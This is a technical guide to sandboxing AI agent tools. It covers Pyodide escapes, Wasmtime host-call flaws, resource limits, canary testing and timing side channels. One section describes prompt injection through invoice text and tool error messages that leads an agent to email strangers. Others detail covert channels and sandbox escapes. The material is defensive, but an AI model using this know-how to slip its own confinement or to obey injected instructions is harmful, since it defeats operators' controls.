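Grist similarly lets operators set `GRIST_SANDBOX_FLAVOR` to `gvisor`, which GCVE lists as a workaround for the flaw. gVisor takes time to start, so Grist starts the Python process once, saves a snapshot and opens later documents from copies of it. The Grist developer in the forum discussion found Pyodide sluggish by comparison, because nobody had done similar optimization for it. He also warned that running gVisor inside Docker requires a patch that removes some of gVisor's protection.

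### Starting again with a smaller Python

Pydantic archived `mcp-run-python` on 30 January 2026 because, according to its *MCP Run Python*, Pyodide offered no way to run Python both safely and with a reasonable delay. Neither of the server's flaws will be fixed, and no setting prevents the escape, so anyone still using the server should replace it.

Its successor, Monty, is a new interpreter, written in Rust, for a subset of Python. It has no equivalent of `ctypes` and no code for opening files or network connections. When a script tries to open a file, the interpreter pauses and passes a description of the request to the host, which decides what to do. By default, a script can read the clock and get random numbers but has no other access, according to Pydantic's *Security Model*. Access to folders works much like WASI's preopens.

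This removes the cause of the Pyodide failures, because the host no longer supplies a function that can perform arbitrary operations. But Monty is still a language-level sandbox. On an ordinary machine, its interpreter runs as native code in a separate process without a container or system call filter. A script that exploited a serious bug in the interpreter could gain the privileges of that process. The process starts with almost no environment variables, which keeps secrets stored there out of its memory, but it may still be able to read the user's files.

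Monty can also run inside WebAssembly, which adds a second barrier. Willison built such a version and called it a sandbox in a sandbox. A script that exploited a bug in the interpreter would still be confined to WebAssembly's linear memory and could use only the functions the host supplied.

Monty normally reuses a process for 1,000 sessions before replacing it, so a script that took over the process could read later sessions. Pydantic advises hosts to use a new process for each session when their users do not trust each other.

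Of these remedies, an external runner in a container is best for existing products that need full Python, and Deno inside a container is a good choice for those that already depend on Pyodide. Monty suits short scripts that mainly combine tool results. In late 2026 it had been available as a replacement for less than a year, so a host that accepts code from strangers should run Monty inside WebAssembly or a container.

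### Finding the real boundary

An operator can find out what confines scripts in a particular installation without attacking it, by assuming that a script has escaped the interpreter and testing what it could reach from there.

An operator can find out where scripts run by starting one that takes a minute and checking the list of running processes in the meantime. If no separate process is busy, the script is running inside the application and may be able to reach all of the application's data. If there is a separate process, its user account and container determine most of what a script could do if it escaped the sandbox.

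To test Pyodide from the JavaScript side, the operator replaces the Python script with a few lines of JavaScript and runs them in the same process with the same settings. The code tries to read a dummy file outside the permitted folder, print a dummy environment variable, contact a test service on the same machine and start a harmless program. If any of these attempts succeeds, the operator should assume a Python script could do the same. A refusal is less conclusive because of the gap in langchain-sandbox, so the operator should also check which folders and networks the container can reach.

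To check Python in Wasmtime, the operator prints the interpreter's imports and looks for anything outside WASI, as with any other component. There is no JavaScript to test. For MicroPython, the list should include the functions that keep the session running.

Two scripts can test whether one user's changes are left over for the next. The first user's script sets a variable, replaces a function in a standard module and writes a temporary file. The second user's script then looks for all three. If it finds any of them, the two users share an interpreter or a folder, and one could tamper with the other's results.

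**Operators should check their settings after an update.** In n8n, `N8N_RUNNERS_MODE` should be `external`. Grist should be version 1.7.9 or later if its sandbox setting is `pyodide`, and the operator should remove any passwords from the environment of the process that runs formulas. The JavaScript test is worth repeating after each update, because a new feature may have added a permission.

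## Reviewing host functions, resource limits and tool results

Every host function enlarges the trusted computing base, because it runs with the host's privileges and a guest can call it at any time, any number of times, with any arguments. The Pyodide escapes went through a function that could run any JavaScript, but a bug in a narrower function can also let a guest escape. A guest can even do damage through functions that work correctly, by tying up the host's disk or returning text that misleads the model.

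### Where host calls go wrong

To delete a folder through WASI, a guest supplies a directory handle, the position of a path in its own memory and the path's length. Johnson, Laufer and colleagues, in *WaVe*, use this call to show how much a runtime has to get right:

1. Check that the whole path lies inside the guest's memory.
2. Copy the path out.
3. Resolve it, including any symbolic links, and check that it stays inside the granted folder.
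4. Call the operating system with the correct options.
5. Translate any error code into WASI's own codes.

The operating system will not catch a mistake in these steps. It treats the host and all its guests as one process, which may use any address in its memory and delete any folder the user could delete.

Native Client once got the first step wrong by adding a request's offset and length without checking for overflow, then comparing the sum with the size of the memory. With 32-bit numbers, an offset of 4,294,967,290 and a length of 16 add up to 10, because the sum wraps around at 2³². The request passes the check, and the host copies data far outside the permitted region. Johnson and colleagues found similar overflows in WAMR and Wasmer.

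Wasmer also made a mistake after the third step. Its function for deleting folders worked out a safe, checked path but then passed the guest's original path to the operating system, so a guest could delete folders outside its own. Eight other Wasmer functions handled paths correctly. Rust could not catch the error because both paths were valid text.

### A review procedure

A reviewer can check each host function against four rules:

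1. Check every position and length the guest supplies. Compare the length with the space left after the position instead of adding the two, so that nothing can overflow.
2. Copy the data first, then check the copy and use only the copy. Otherwise a guest with several threads could change the data after the check. So could a guest that the host calls back during the request.
3. Limit the work that one call can cause, including the bytes copied, the entries stored and the time spent waiting.
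4. Take a handle instead of a name wherever possible. If a function receives the name of a file, it opens that file with the host's privileges, and its own checks are the only protection.

Suppose the invoice tool is a plain module and the host has already fetched the exchange rates. This host function looks one up:

```rust
fn rate(mut caller: Caller<'_, Host>, ptr: u32, len: u32) -> Result<u64> {
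    ensure!(len == 3, "a currency code has three letters");
    let memory = caller.get_export("memory")
        .and_then(|e| e.into_memory())
        .context("no memory")?;
    let mut code = [0u8; 3];
    memory.read(&caller, ptr as usize, &mut code)?;
    caller.data().rates.get(&code).copied().context("unknown currency")
}
```

Wasmtime's `read` checks the range and copies the bytes in one step. The host function never copies more than three bytes, and it searches a fixed table, so the guest cannot use an unexpected currency code to reach anything outside it. If any line fails, the guest traps.

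Rust's type system can also help a developer prevent mistakes like Wasmer's. The function that checks a path returns a separate type, such as `CheckedPath`, and the code that calls the operating system accepts only that type. A programmer who passes the original path then gets a compiler error.

For components, the runtime's generated code follows the first two rules, so the reviewer can concentrate on limits and handles, which that code does not determine.

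### Two flaws in Wasmtime's WASI code

In 2026, Wasmtime's own WASI functions failed to enforce limits on how much a guest can make the host do (the third kind) and on what a handle permits (the fourth).

GitLab's *CVE-2026-27572* (2026) describes a crash in Wasmtime's code for web requests. Wasmtime stored a request's header fields in a data structure that panics when it grows too large. A panic is Rust's response to an error it cannot handle. A guest could add fields in a loop until the host panicked, which could stop every other tool in the process. According to Docker's *CVE-2026-27572*, patched versions trap instead, which stops only the guest.

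A broader advisory came out on the same day, 24 February. GitHub's *Wasmtime WASI implementations are vulnerable to guest-controlled resource exhaustion* (2026) lists several ways to use up the host's memory. Guests could open handles without limit, request huge blocks of random bytes, or pass the host very long text. The last problem affected most host functions that take text or a list, including those that developers had written for their own tools.

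Wasmtime's developers responded with limits on each of these. Version 42 and later apply them by default. In the fixes for older versions, including 36, they set the limits so high that existing programs would not be affected. A host that stays on version 36 therefore has to set lower values itself.

The other flaw, GHSA-4ch3-9j33-3pmj, let a guest change read-only files. RustSec's *WASI hard links and renames bypass wasmtime-wasi's FilePerms for destination* (2026) listed it on 24 June. Suppose the invoice tool can only read files in `/invoices` but can write files in `/reports`. A hostile guest could create a hard link, `/reports/x.pdf`, to `/invoices/acme.pdf`, then open the file through the link and change the amount on the original invoice.

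According to the official record, CVE-2026-58494, the flaw occurred because Wasmtime checked the permissions of the two directories when a guest created a link or renamed a file, but did not compare the permissions for the files in them. Versions 24.0.11, 36.0.12, 45.0.3 and 46.0.1 fix this.

GitHub's *wasmtime-wasi* (2026) describes a related flaw from earlier in June. A guest could empty a read-only file by opening it with the "truncate" option, because Wasmtime did not count truncation as writing. This worked when the host had restricted the files but left full permissions on the directory. The hard-link attack probably needed the same combination. Making both the files and the directory read-only is safer.

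A reviewer can test a read-only grant by trying every operation that might change a file, including writing to it, truncating, linking, renaming or deleting it, and changing its timestamps. A test of writing alone would have missed both flaws.

### What WaVe proves about host calls

WaVe, which Johnson and colleagues published in 2023, is a runtime whose host calls carry a computer-checked proof. It implements 45 WASI calls on Linux and macOS. The proof covers three properties:

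- The host reads and writes only the guest's own linear memory on the guest's behalf.
- The guest can access only files inside its assigned folder.
- The guest can create only ordinary internet sockets and connect only to addresses on a list it cannot change.

The developers wrote a short description of what each system call can do. For example, reading a file may write a certain number of bytes at a certain address. A separate policy, only 43 lines long, defines which effects are safe. For memory, each access must satisfy:

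address ≥ base and address + length < base + memory size

Neither sum may overflow. A tool called Prusti then examines the code of every host call for all possible arguments. If any argument could cause an unsafe effect, the code does not compile. Prusti would have rejected both the overflow in Native Client and the unchecked path in Wasmer.

The policy holds when the guest starts and each call preserves it, so it holds after any sequence of calls. With this guarantee, WaVe still spent less time on host calls in seven application benchmarks than the version of Wasmtime that Johnson and colleagues tested.

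The proof assumes that each guest runs one thread and that no other process changes the folder at the same time. It does not cover the code that loads the guest. Users must also trust the operating system, Prusti and about 1,360 lines of specifications and supporting code.

Neither of the Wasmtime flaws would have violated WaVe's policy. The header flaw crashes the host without breaking isolation. In the hard-link attack, both names are inside permitted folders, and the policy does not distinguish reading from writing. Johnson and colleagues designed the policy so that developers can extend it, but someone has to think of the missing rule first. WaVe's own tests revealed a similar gap, in which the runtime failed to close a folder when a guest finished. Repeated failures could exhaust the host's supply of open files, but the proof did not rule them out.

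WaVe's most useful lesson for developers of agent tools is to keep the safety rules in one short file, where a reviewer can read them all. WaVe does not run components, so it is not an alternative to Wasmtime for most agent tools.

### Limits on time and memory

Wasmtime has two ways to stop a guest that runs too long. With fuel, the host gives the guest a budget, and the compiled code subtracts roughly one unit for each instruction. With epochs, the host advances a counter at regular intervals, and the guest's code checks at every function call and loop whether the counter has reached a deadline.

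According to Wasmtime's *Interrupting Wasm Execution*, epochs slow a program by about 10%, and fuel slows it more. But fuel always stops the same program at the same instruction, while the point where epochs stop it depends on how busy the machine is. This makes fuel better for tests and for charging customers by use. For most tools, including the invoice tool, epochs are better.

When a guest reaches its limit, the host can end it with a trap or pause it and let other work run. Pausing suits a server that has to keep running, since a trap cannot be undone. Wasmtime's *Enum UpdateDeadline* also lets the host extend an epoch deadline.

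Neither fuel limits nor epoch limits interrupt a host function. A guest uses no fuel while it waits for a web server, and the epoch check happens only when the guest's own code resumes. Each host function that can wait therefore needs its own timeout.

For memory, Wasmtime calls a limiter in the host whenever a guest requests more, and the limiter approves or refuses. Most programs stop with an out-of-memory error after a refusal. These lines set the main limits for the invoice tool:

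```rust
config.epoch_interruption(true);

let limits = StoreLimitsBuilder::new().memory_size(256 << 20).build();
// Store `limits` in the host's state before the next line.
store.limiter(|host| &mut host.limits);
store.set_epoch_deadline(300);
store.set_hostcall_fuel(1 << 20);
```

A background thread calls `engine.increment_epoch()` every 100 milliseconds, so 300 steps take 30 seconds. The other values are a reasonable starting point for a folder of ordinary invoices:

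| Limit | Wasmtime's default from version 42 | Invoice tool |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | None | 30 seconds |
| Wait for one web request | Set separately | 5 seconds |
| Linear memory | Up to 4 GiB for a 32-bit memory | 256 MiB |
| Data passed to the host in one call | 128 MiB | 1 MiB |
| Open handles | 1 million | 1,000 |
| Random bytes in one call | 64 MiB | 1 KiB |
| HTTP headers | 32 KiB | 8 KiB |

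The memory limit applies to each linear memory separately, so a tool made of three components could use 768 MiB. A limiter in Wasmtime's source code instead counts every increase in memory toward a single limit. Neither approach counts memory that the host allocates for the guest, so the limits on handles and data also matter.

The developer should run the tool on its largest real folder and set each limit to several times what the tool used in that run. A deadline that is too strict would make the tool fail whenever the machine was busy.

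### Slowing the whole machine through the disk

A guest can stay within all these limits and still make the machine almost unusable. In *Exploring and Exploiting the Resource Isolation Attack Surface of WebAssembly Containers*, Yu, Zhan and colleagues (2025) traced which system calls a guest could trigger through Wasmtime 24.0.0 and Wasmer 4.3.2. They then wrote guests that made those calls repeatedly, and they measured how fast other programs could use the disk.

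File synchronisation produced the most striking result. Programs normally write to a cache in memory, and the operating system copies the data to disk later. A synchronisation call forces the system to copy the data immediately. One Wasmtime guest that repeated this call cut other programs' disk write speed from 237.5 to 0.1 MB/s while using only about 10% of a processor.

| Guest's activity | Write speed left, Wasmtime | Write speed left, Wasmer |
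|---|---|---|
| None | 237.5 MB/s | 237.5 MB/s |
| Synchronising file data | 0.10 MB/s | 62.85 MB/s |
| Synchronising data and file details | 0.10 MB/s | 3.82 MB/s |
| Creating and deleting files | 4.08 MB/s | 4.59 MB/s |
| Writing large blocks | 0.68 MB/s | 0.68 MB/s |
| Reading large blocks | 0.02 MB/s | 0.04 MB/s |

Wasmer did better on data synchronisation because it only waited for earlier writes to finish and didn't force them onto the disk. Reading large blocks did the most damage, and an attacker needs only read access to do it. But the files must be too large for the operating system to keep in memory, and a folder of invoices rarely contains any that large.

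The figures probably overstate the danger on a current server. The test machine had a spinning hard disk, which is far slower than a solid-state drive at scattered requests because it has to move a mechanical arm for each one. The normal read speed of 456 MB/s is also more than a single hard disk can usually deliver, so the baseline probably included data cached in memory. Both runtime versions were already old when the study appeared in September 2025. Still, the limits that Wasmtime gained in 2026 would not stop this attack, because they restrict memory and data size, not the number of synchronisation calls.

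Other attacks used device files. Yu and colleagues gave a Wasmtime guest access to `/dev`, the folder through which Linux programs reach devices. The guest could open `/dev/ptmx` repeatedly until it used up the system's pseudo-terminals, of which Linux typically allows 4,096. After that, nobody could open a new shell or log in remotely. Wasmer blocked sharing `/dev` under its own name but allowed it under another, such as `/dev1`. Hosts should not share this folder with any tool, whatever name it is given.

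Linux cgroups can limit the processor time, disk traffic and network traffic of a group of processes. The XFS file system can limit disk space and the number of files. Neither runtime set these limits, so the operator has to apply them to the process that runs the guest. Yu and colleagues recommend both but argue that cgroups alone are not enough, because the kernel does some of the work outside the guest's process. In the synchronisation test, the whole system was about 25% busy, but the guest accounted for only 10%. Some of that difference may have been time spent waiting for the disk. Yu and colleagues did not repeat the attacks with cgroups in place.

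The most direct remedy is for the host to replace WASI's synchronisation function with one that allows, say, one call per second. The invoice tool does not need this limit, because it cannot write and so has no new data to force onto the disk. The 30-second deadline also ends any attack, provided the agent does not call the tool again. A host that gives strangers' tools write access should give them a separate disk or run them in a virtual machine whose total disk traffic it can limit.

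### Confused deputies and the text a tool returns

The sandbox does not inspect the answer a tool returns, even when the tool respects every limit. Norm Hardy described a similar danger in his 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*.

Hardy's example was a compiler on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write in a system folder, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file for its debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same folder, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler used its own permission to write the debugging output as well as the statistics.

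Capabilities solve this problem because the user passes the compiler an open handle for the debugging output instead of a file name. A user without access to the billing file has no handle for that file to pass. The rule against bare names in host functions is meant to prevent the same problem.

An agent with an email tool becomes a confused deputy when it follows an instruction in an invoice to email a stranger. The invoice's author has no right to use the email tool, but the agent does. Handles do not help here, because the model receives the user's request and the invoice's text as one stream of words, with nothing that reliably marks which sentences carry the user's authority.

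If a tool returns a secret, such as a key or a private file, the model may repeat it to another tool, and the agent's software may log it or send it to the company that runs the model.

The invoice tool can avoid most of this through its WIT types. Its `total` function returns two numbers on success but free text on failure. If the error message quotes the invoice, as in "unknown currency: ...", an attacker can put instructions there. A fixed list of errors closes this route:

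```wit
enum failure { unreadable-invoice, unknown-currency, no-rate }

export total: func(month: string) -> result<summary, failure>;
```

A hijacked tool could still return a false total or hide up to 96 bits of data in the two numbers, but it could not return text to the model.

Tools that summarise web pages or read email have to return text. The host can limit the text's length and label it as untrusted, but a model may still follow instructions in it. It is more reliable to restrict what the agent can do afterwards, for example by asking the user before the agent sends any message to a new address.

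### Tracing seeded data into tool results

SandScope, the scanner described in *MCP-SandboxScan*, tests for such leaks by planting unique strings, called canaries, before it runs a tool. It puts different canaries in environment variables, in a file and in the arguments of each call, then searches the parts of the answer that would reach a model. A match shows which source the text came from.

SandScope also detects canaries that a tool has split up or encoded in simple ways, such as base64. It cannot detect encrypted, compressed or summarised data, so finding no match does not prove that a tool is safe.

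The first test used 30 small programs with known behaviour. SandScope correctly flagged 16 and cleared 12, with no false alarms. It missed two programs that imitated malware contacting its controller, because nothing in their output revealed this behaviour.

The second test used 100 popular MCP repositories from GitHub. SandScope identified 91 that it could try to run, but only 35 started and answered requests. Most of the others failed to build or start. In a deeper scan of those 35, SandScope called tools that seemed unlikely to change anything, using generated arguments. It completed the scan for 33 servers and found canaries in the answers from 12, with 60 matches in total.

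These 12 servers are not necessarily vulnerable. In one case, a tool for inspecting the environment returned a canary from an environment variable, and a real key in that variable would have reached the model in the same way. In another, the server rejected an invented repository name and repeated it in the error message. That match shows only that the tool echoed its input. The paper does not report how many of the 12 servers only echoed their input.

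Most of the real servers ran natively, so the result is also not evidence about WebAssembly. Under WASI, the environment tool could have read only the variables that the host passed to it. But a sandboxed tool with permission to read a folder can return anything in it, just as a native tool can.

SandScope also compared tools' declared behavior with their actual behavior. Four of the 33 servers showed signs of network activity that their descriptions did not suggest. A component's list of imports would have been a better guide than a description.

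Developers can use the same method on their own tools. For the invoice tool, they would add an invoice with a canary in its notes field and another in its currency field, then request the total. Neither canary should appear in the answer, even when the tool reports an error. They should repeat the test with damaged files, because error messages often quote the data that caused them.

### Keeping keys outside the sandbox

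A tool cannot return a key that it never receives. When the host adds the exchange-rate site's API key on the tool's behalf, each request goes through four steps:

1. The tool sends its request without a key. If its library insists on one, the host supplies a meaningless placeholder.
2. The host, or a proxy next to it, checks that the request is going to `rates.example.com` over HTTPS.
3. It removes any key or placeholder from the authorisation header and inserts the real key.
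4. It sends the request and returns the response to the tool.

The proxy should replace the placeholder only in that header. If it did so anywhere in the request, a hostile tool could put the placeholder in a comment or a file name, and the site might store the real key where others could read it.

A site can also redirect a request to another address, and the proxy must not send the key there. Some services repeat a request's headers in their error messages or test pages, so the proxy should search each response for the key and remove it before passing the response to the tool.

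This is easier for a component than for a native program. A component passes its request to a host function before encryption, so the host can change the header directly. A native program usually encrypts the request itself, so a proxy has to decrypt it before changing the header, and the program must accept the proxy's certificate.

The tool can still use the key, even though it cannot read or copy it. If the key permits closing the account, a hostile tool can request that, and the proxy will add the key to the request, becoming a confused deputy itself. The user should therefore create a key that can only read exchange rates, and the proxy should reject every other kind of request.

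## Reducing leaks through timing and speculative execution

A proxy keeps an API key away from a tool only if the key is also outside the process that runs the tool. Guests on one machine share its processor, which keeps traces of recent work in its caches. A guest that can measure time precisely enough may be able to infer data it has no permission to read. Restricting clocks, hardening compiled code and detecting attacks can slow such leaks, but moving the secrets elsewhere is more reliable.

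### A leak through the cache

A side channel reveals information through a program's side effects, such as its running time, rather than its output. The processor's cache is a common side channel. It holds copies of recently used data and is typically tens of nanoseconds faster to read than main memory.

Suppose the invoice tool and a stranger's guest take turns on one processor. The stranger's guest fills the cache with its own data, waits while the invoice tool looks up a currency in a large table, and then reads its data again. If one read is slow, the invoice tool's data has probably replaced the guest's data in that part of the cache. This suggests which part of the table the tool used, and so which currency was on the invoice.

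Some timing attacks reveal which memory locations a tool accessed, but not their contents. Developers of cryptographic libraries prevent many such leaks by writing code whose memory accesses do not depend on secret data. In *Dynamic Process Isolation*, Schwarzl, Borrello and colleagues (2021) point out that this does not work against speculative execution attacks, which leak the data itself.

### How speculation passes a bounds check

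A processor often reaches a check before it has the data needed to evaluate it. It predicts the result from earlier results and continues without waiting. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the work and takes the other path, but any data it fetched in the meantime stays in the cache.

Suppose a program checks that a position lies inside a table before reading from it. After many valid positions, the processor predicts that the next one will be valid too. If it is not, the processor may briefly read beyond the table and use the value there to choose a second address to read. The program never receives the value, but the second read leaves a trace in the cache that depends on that value. Validating the bytecode does not prevent this leak because the program performs its check correctly.

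Leaks through speculative execution are worse when guests run in the same process as secrets, because the host and all its guests share one address space. A mispredicted read can reach any of it, including the host's keys. The attacker also supplies the code that makes the read, so the attack does not require a bug in the victim's code.

*Swivel* (Disselkoen, Moghimi and colleagues, 2021) describes two further attacks. Guests share the processor's branch predictors, so a hostile guest can train them to make another guest or the host leak its own data. Such attacks can also work between processes.

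### Wasmtime's default protections

Guard pages help against speculative leaks as well as ordinary errors. Wasmtime's default layout uses them, so most accesses to a 32-bit memory have no explicit bounds check for the processor to mispredict. In a Bytecode Alliance (2020) discussion, developers proposed treating this layout as the Spectre-safe option on x86.

Where the compiler does insert a check, Wasmtime also masks the address. Fallin (2022) explains in *Implement Spectre mitigations* that a conditional move selects either the real address or a safe one, such as zero. The processor does not predict this choice, so on a mispredicted path it uses the safe address until it detects the misprediction.

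Wasmtime's *Security* lists this protection for explicit memory checks and function table lookups. Wasmtime also protects `br_table`, an instruction that chooses between several branches, by directing mispredicted execution to a fixed location. The documentation calls these measures basic.

These defenses do not cover every wrong prediction about where an indirect call or a return will go. An Arm engineer in a Bytecode Alliance (2022) discussion doubted that hardware checks on jump targets would help, because most processors do not raise the resulting errors while speculating. Arm recommended adding a barrier instruction after each conditional move, in case future processors start predicting those moves too.

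According to JuliaLang, turning off fault handling in Wasmtime also turns off the Spectre protections, so users can remove the masks by accident. Without fault handling, the compiler has to insert explicit memory checks, which are the checks that most need masking.

### Swivel's stronger protection and its cost

Swivel compiled a guest's code into blocks that contained no jumps except at the end, and each block masked its own memory addresses. If the processor mispredicted a jump, it landed at the start of another block, where masking still applied. The software version also avoided the usual return instruction, because an attacker can manipulate the processor's prediction of where a return will go.

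Swivel offered a randomised and a deterministic variant to stop one guest from manipulating another's branch predictions. The randomised variant placed each guest's code at an unpredictable address and cleared some predictions when control passed between guest and host. This made attacks harder but not impossible. The deterministic variant aimed to eliminate them, for example by replacing conditional branches with jumps whose predictions the host could clear. A second version of Swivel used security features in newer Intel processors.

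Disselkoen and colleagues measured the extra running time on a standard set of programs, and the number of requests a web server could handle:

| Version | Extra running time | Small web pages per second | Image classifications per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | None | 4,810 | 2.05 |
| Software, randomised | At most 10.3% | 803 | 2.03 |
| Software, deterministic | 3.3% to 86.1% | 2,900 | 1.11 |
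| Intel features, randomised | At most 6.1% | 898 | 2.02 |
| Intel features, deterministic | 8.0% to 240.2% | 3,500 | 1.26 |

The randomised variants added little overhead to long calculations but had to copy the guest's code for each new instance. This made them the slowest option for short requests, a serious drawback for agent hosts that start a new instance for every call. All the variants were still much faster than preventing speculation with barrier instructions, which slowed the same programs by a factor of 1.8 to 7.3.

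The attacks used to test Swivel had access to a precise timer and an instruction for clearing the cache, neither of which WebAssembly normally provides. The tests therefore showed that compiled WebAssembly could leak data, but not how easily an attacker could exploit this in practice. Swivel extended the Lucet runtime, which has been retired, so hosts cannot simply turn it on today. It also assumed that the host process held no secrets, a condition current hosts can meet without Swivel.

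### Treating the clock as a capability

A guest must be able to measure time to read a cache trace. WASI's separate `monotonic-clock` interface provides elapsed time in nanoseconds. In 2020, pchickey noted in *wasi-common* that these readings were as precise as the operating system's and proposed a less precise option.

Many components import the clock through their standard library, so the host often cannot leave it out. It can supply a different clock instead, because Wasmtime keeps the clock as an object in the host's state and takes the guest's readings from it. This one moves in steps of 100 milliseconds:

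```rust
const STEP: u64 = 100_000_000; // nanoseconds

struct CoarseClock(std::time::Instant);

impl HostMonotonicClock for CoarseClock {
    fn resolution(&self) -> u64 { STEP }
    fn now(&self) -> u64 {
        self.0.elapsed().as_nanos() as u64 / STEP * STEP
    }
}

wasi.monotonic_clock(CoarseClock(std::time::Instant::now()));
```

The invoice tool can still handle timeouts with this clock. By the five tests for a grant, the clock is a capability at the component's boundary, like a preopen. The import both identifies the clock and lets the component read it. An intermediate component can pass on a coarser version.

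A coarse or noisy clock only slows an attack, as Cloudflare's *Security model* acknowledges. If each measurement has random noise σ and the attacker is looking for a difference d, averaging reveals the difference after roughly this many measurements:

n ≈ (σ / d)²

An attacker needs about 10,000 measurements to detect a difference of 10 nanoseconds when the noise is 1 microsecond. The attacker can also repeat the event within each measurement, so that the differences add up to one that a coarse clock can detect.

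Guests can often find other ways to measure time:

- **Threads.** One thread can count in shared memory while another works, as a participant in a Bytecode Alliance (2024) discussion pointed out. WASI's planned cooperative threads are less useful for this, because only one runs at a time.
- **Network replies.** A remote server can record when messages arrive. Even if the guest cannot send requests, whoever calls it can time its answer.
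- **Files.** A guest that can write to a folder may be able to read the time from a new file's timestamp.
- **Browser functions.** XS-Leaks lists timeouts, message channels and animations among the features that can serve as clocks.

The host should therefore leave shared-memory threads off and restrict the network as well as the clock. The invoice tool can contact only the exchange-rate site, so it can't use a timing server that the attacker controls. An attacker would be limited to whatever timing information that site provides.

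### What happened to Cloudflare's defences

Cloudflare Workers runs JavaScript and WebAssembly from thousands of customers in one process. Its clocks advance only after input or output, not during calculation, and it forbids threads and shared memory. Since March 2026, Cloudflare has offered similar sandboxes for code written by AI agents, according to *Cloudflare says containers are too slow for AI agent sandboxing*.

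In 2021, Schwarzl, Borrello and colleagues used an external time server to leak 120 bits per hour from the Workers software despite its frozen clock. They proposed dynamic process isolation, which monitors each program and moves suspicious ones into their own process. The isolated programs keep running, so a false alarm slows a customer's service somewhat but does not interrupt it.

The detector divided the number of branches a program executed by the number of times the processor looked up the location of the program's code. Attacks repeat a small piece of code with many branches, so their ratio is unusually high. With a threshold of 4,096, the detector flagged 0.61% of ordinary programs and slowed the service by about 2%. A stricter threshold of 1,024 would have flagged 21.41%. An attack that stayed below the 4,096 threshold leaked about 1 bit per hour.

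Cloudflare put this defence into production, but Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service*, still leaked a login token from their own test program on the live service. The attack leaked 12 bits per second, 360 times the 2021 rate, with about 99% accuracy. At that speed, leaking a 256-bit key takes about 21 seconds, down from more than two hours.

The detector failed for two reasons. It isolated a program only after the program had finished, and some programs could run for hours. The attack's network traffic also lowered the ratio the detector measured. Cloudflare could fix the first problem by checking programs as they run, and it has since improved its handling of long-running ones. The second is harder because an attacker can mix an attack with any amount of ordinary work.

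Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues conclude that nobody can prevent remote timing if a guest is allowed to connect to remote hosts. Timing from a server about 1,200 kilometres away was accurate enough for their purposes. In August 2026, Cloudflare's *Security model* still described remote timing attacks as unsuccessful in production, so its readers may overestimate how much protection a frozen clock provides.

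These results do not transfer directly to Wasmtime, because the attack relied on how V8 stored certain JavaScript objects. The attack worked best at night, when the machines were less busy. Schwarzl and Pedersen report in *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers* that Cloudflare has blocked this attack and found no sign that anyone had used it against customers.

### Protection keys, processes and cores

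Cloudflare's newer defences rely partly on hardware. Memory protection keys let a processor label regions of memory and refuse access to a thread without the right key. Corry and Gupta explain in *Safe in the sandbox* that Cloudflare has about 12 keys for thousands of programs. If it assigns them at random, an attacker and a victim have different keys in 11 of 12 cases, or about 92%.

Cloudflare also rotates the keys so that no two sandboxes within 32 GiB of each other share a key. This stops a common type of attack that can reach only nearby memory. A newer layout in V8 removes many of the full memory addresses that the 2026 attack used. Schwarzl and Pedersen consider neither measure a complete fix for Spectre.

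A separate process gives each guest its own address space, so a mispredicted read cannot simply follow an address into another guest's memory. Cloudflare estimates that running one process per customer could take ten times as much processor time, because its servers switch between thousands of tiny programs every second. An agent host with 20 tools doesn't have this problem, so it should use separate processes.

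Processes still share caches and branch predictors, so the operating system and processor microcode need regular updates. A virtual machine adds another boundary but has the same weakness if it shares a processor with other users' workloads.

Sharing a core is especially risky. With hyperthreading, one core runs two threads at once, and they share its fastest caches and some of its predictors. Many cloud providers therefore do not assign the two threads to different customers. All but one of Swivel's variants required hyperthreading to be off. Giving each customer whole cores closes these channels while the customer is using those cores, but it leaves some capacity idle. The cores usually still share a larger cache, through which researchers have sent data between virtual machines.

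### Signals between cooperating guests

In the attacks described so far, the victim leaks data unintentionally. A covert channel lets two cooperating guests communicate without permission. Careful programming cannot prevent this, since the sender is designed to leak data.

Suppose the same publisher supplies a hostile invoice reader, which has no network access, and a hostile currency tool, which has network access but cannot read the invoices. The invoice reader can compute heavily for one second to send a 1 and stay idle for one second to send a 0. The currency tool detects these signals by repeatedly timing a fixed task, which takes longer when the invoice reader is busy. At one bit per second, a 16-digit card number takes less than a minute to transmit, and the currency tool can then send it over the network without either tool exceeding its permissions.

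A guest can detect such a slow signal without a precise clock. The disk attack by Yu and colleagues slowed other programs so much that a guest could notice the slowdown even with the coarse clock above. Limits on each guest's processor and disk use weaken the signal but rarely remove it.

Splitting the invoice tool therefore protects well against a bug in one part, but less well against a publisher who wrote every part. Running the parts at different times, with a new instance for each call, removes the simplest signals. If data must not leak, the tool with network access should run on a different machine from the tool that handles the data, or come from a publisher the user trusts. The host must also prevent the agent from carrying messages between the two tools, because an attacker can usually do this more easily than use the cache.

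### Choosing defences for a laptop or a service

The order of work matters, because a secret that is not in the process needs no protection from the guests there.

1. **List the secrets in the process that runs untrusted tools.** These include API keys, the agent's conversation, other customers' data and anything in the host's environment variables.
2. **Move them out.** Run the tools in a separate process that starts without these secrets, and let a proxy add keys to outgoing requests.
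3. **Separate the tools that handle different people's data.** Each customer needs at least a separate process, and preferably a virtual machine.
4. **Add the cheaper defences.** Keep Wasmtime's default protections on, supply a coarse clock, turn off shared-memory threads and allow only the necessary sites.
5. **Decide whether customers may share cores or machines.** The answer depends on how valuable their data is.

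*LeakLess* (Rostamipoor, Ghavamnia and Polychronakis, 2025) offers a broader version of the proxy for the second step. It extends Spin, the WebAssembly platform that wasmcp also uses. Developers mark the sensitive values in their code, and LeakLess keeps those values encrypted in the shared process. A separate process decrypts them when a request leaves, so a guest that leaks the shared memory gets these values only in encrypted form.

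LeakLess reduced throughput by up to 8.5% when its second process ran on the same machine and 2.8% when it ran on another. Of 449 public applications that contained sensitive data, LeakLess could fully protect 407 and partly protect 33. It cannot protect data that a tool has to process unencrypted, as the invoice tool's PDF parser does.

Rostamipoor and colleagues choose where to run the decrypting process based on the attack they expect. A separate process on the same machine is enough to guard against leaks within one process. Attacks between processes require a separate virtual machine, and attacks between virtual machines require a separate computer.

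A limit on running time is less useful than it was, because in 30 seconds an attacker could leak one bit at the 2021 rate but 360 bits at the 2026 rate, not counting preparation. The host should also limit how often an untrusted tool can run.

| | Single-user laptop | Service with many customers |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets at risk | The user's keys and the agent's conversation | Every customer's keys and data |
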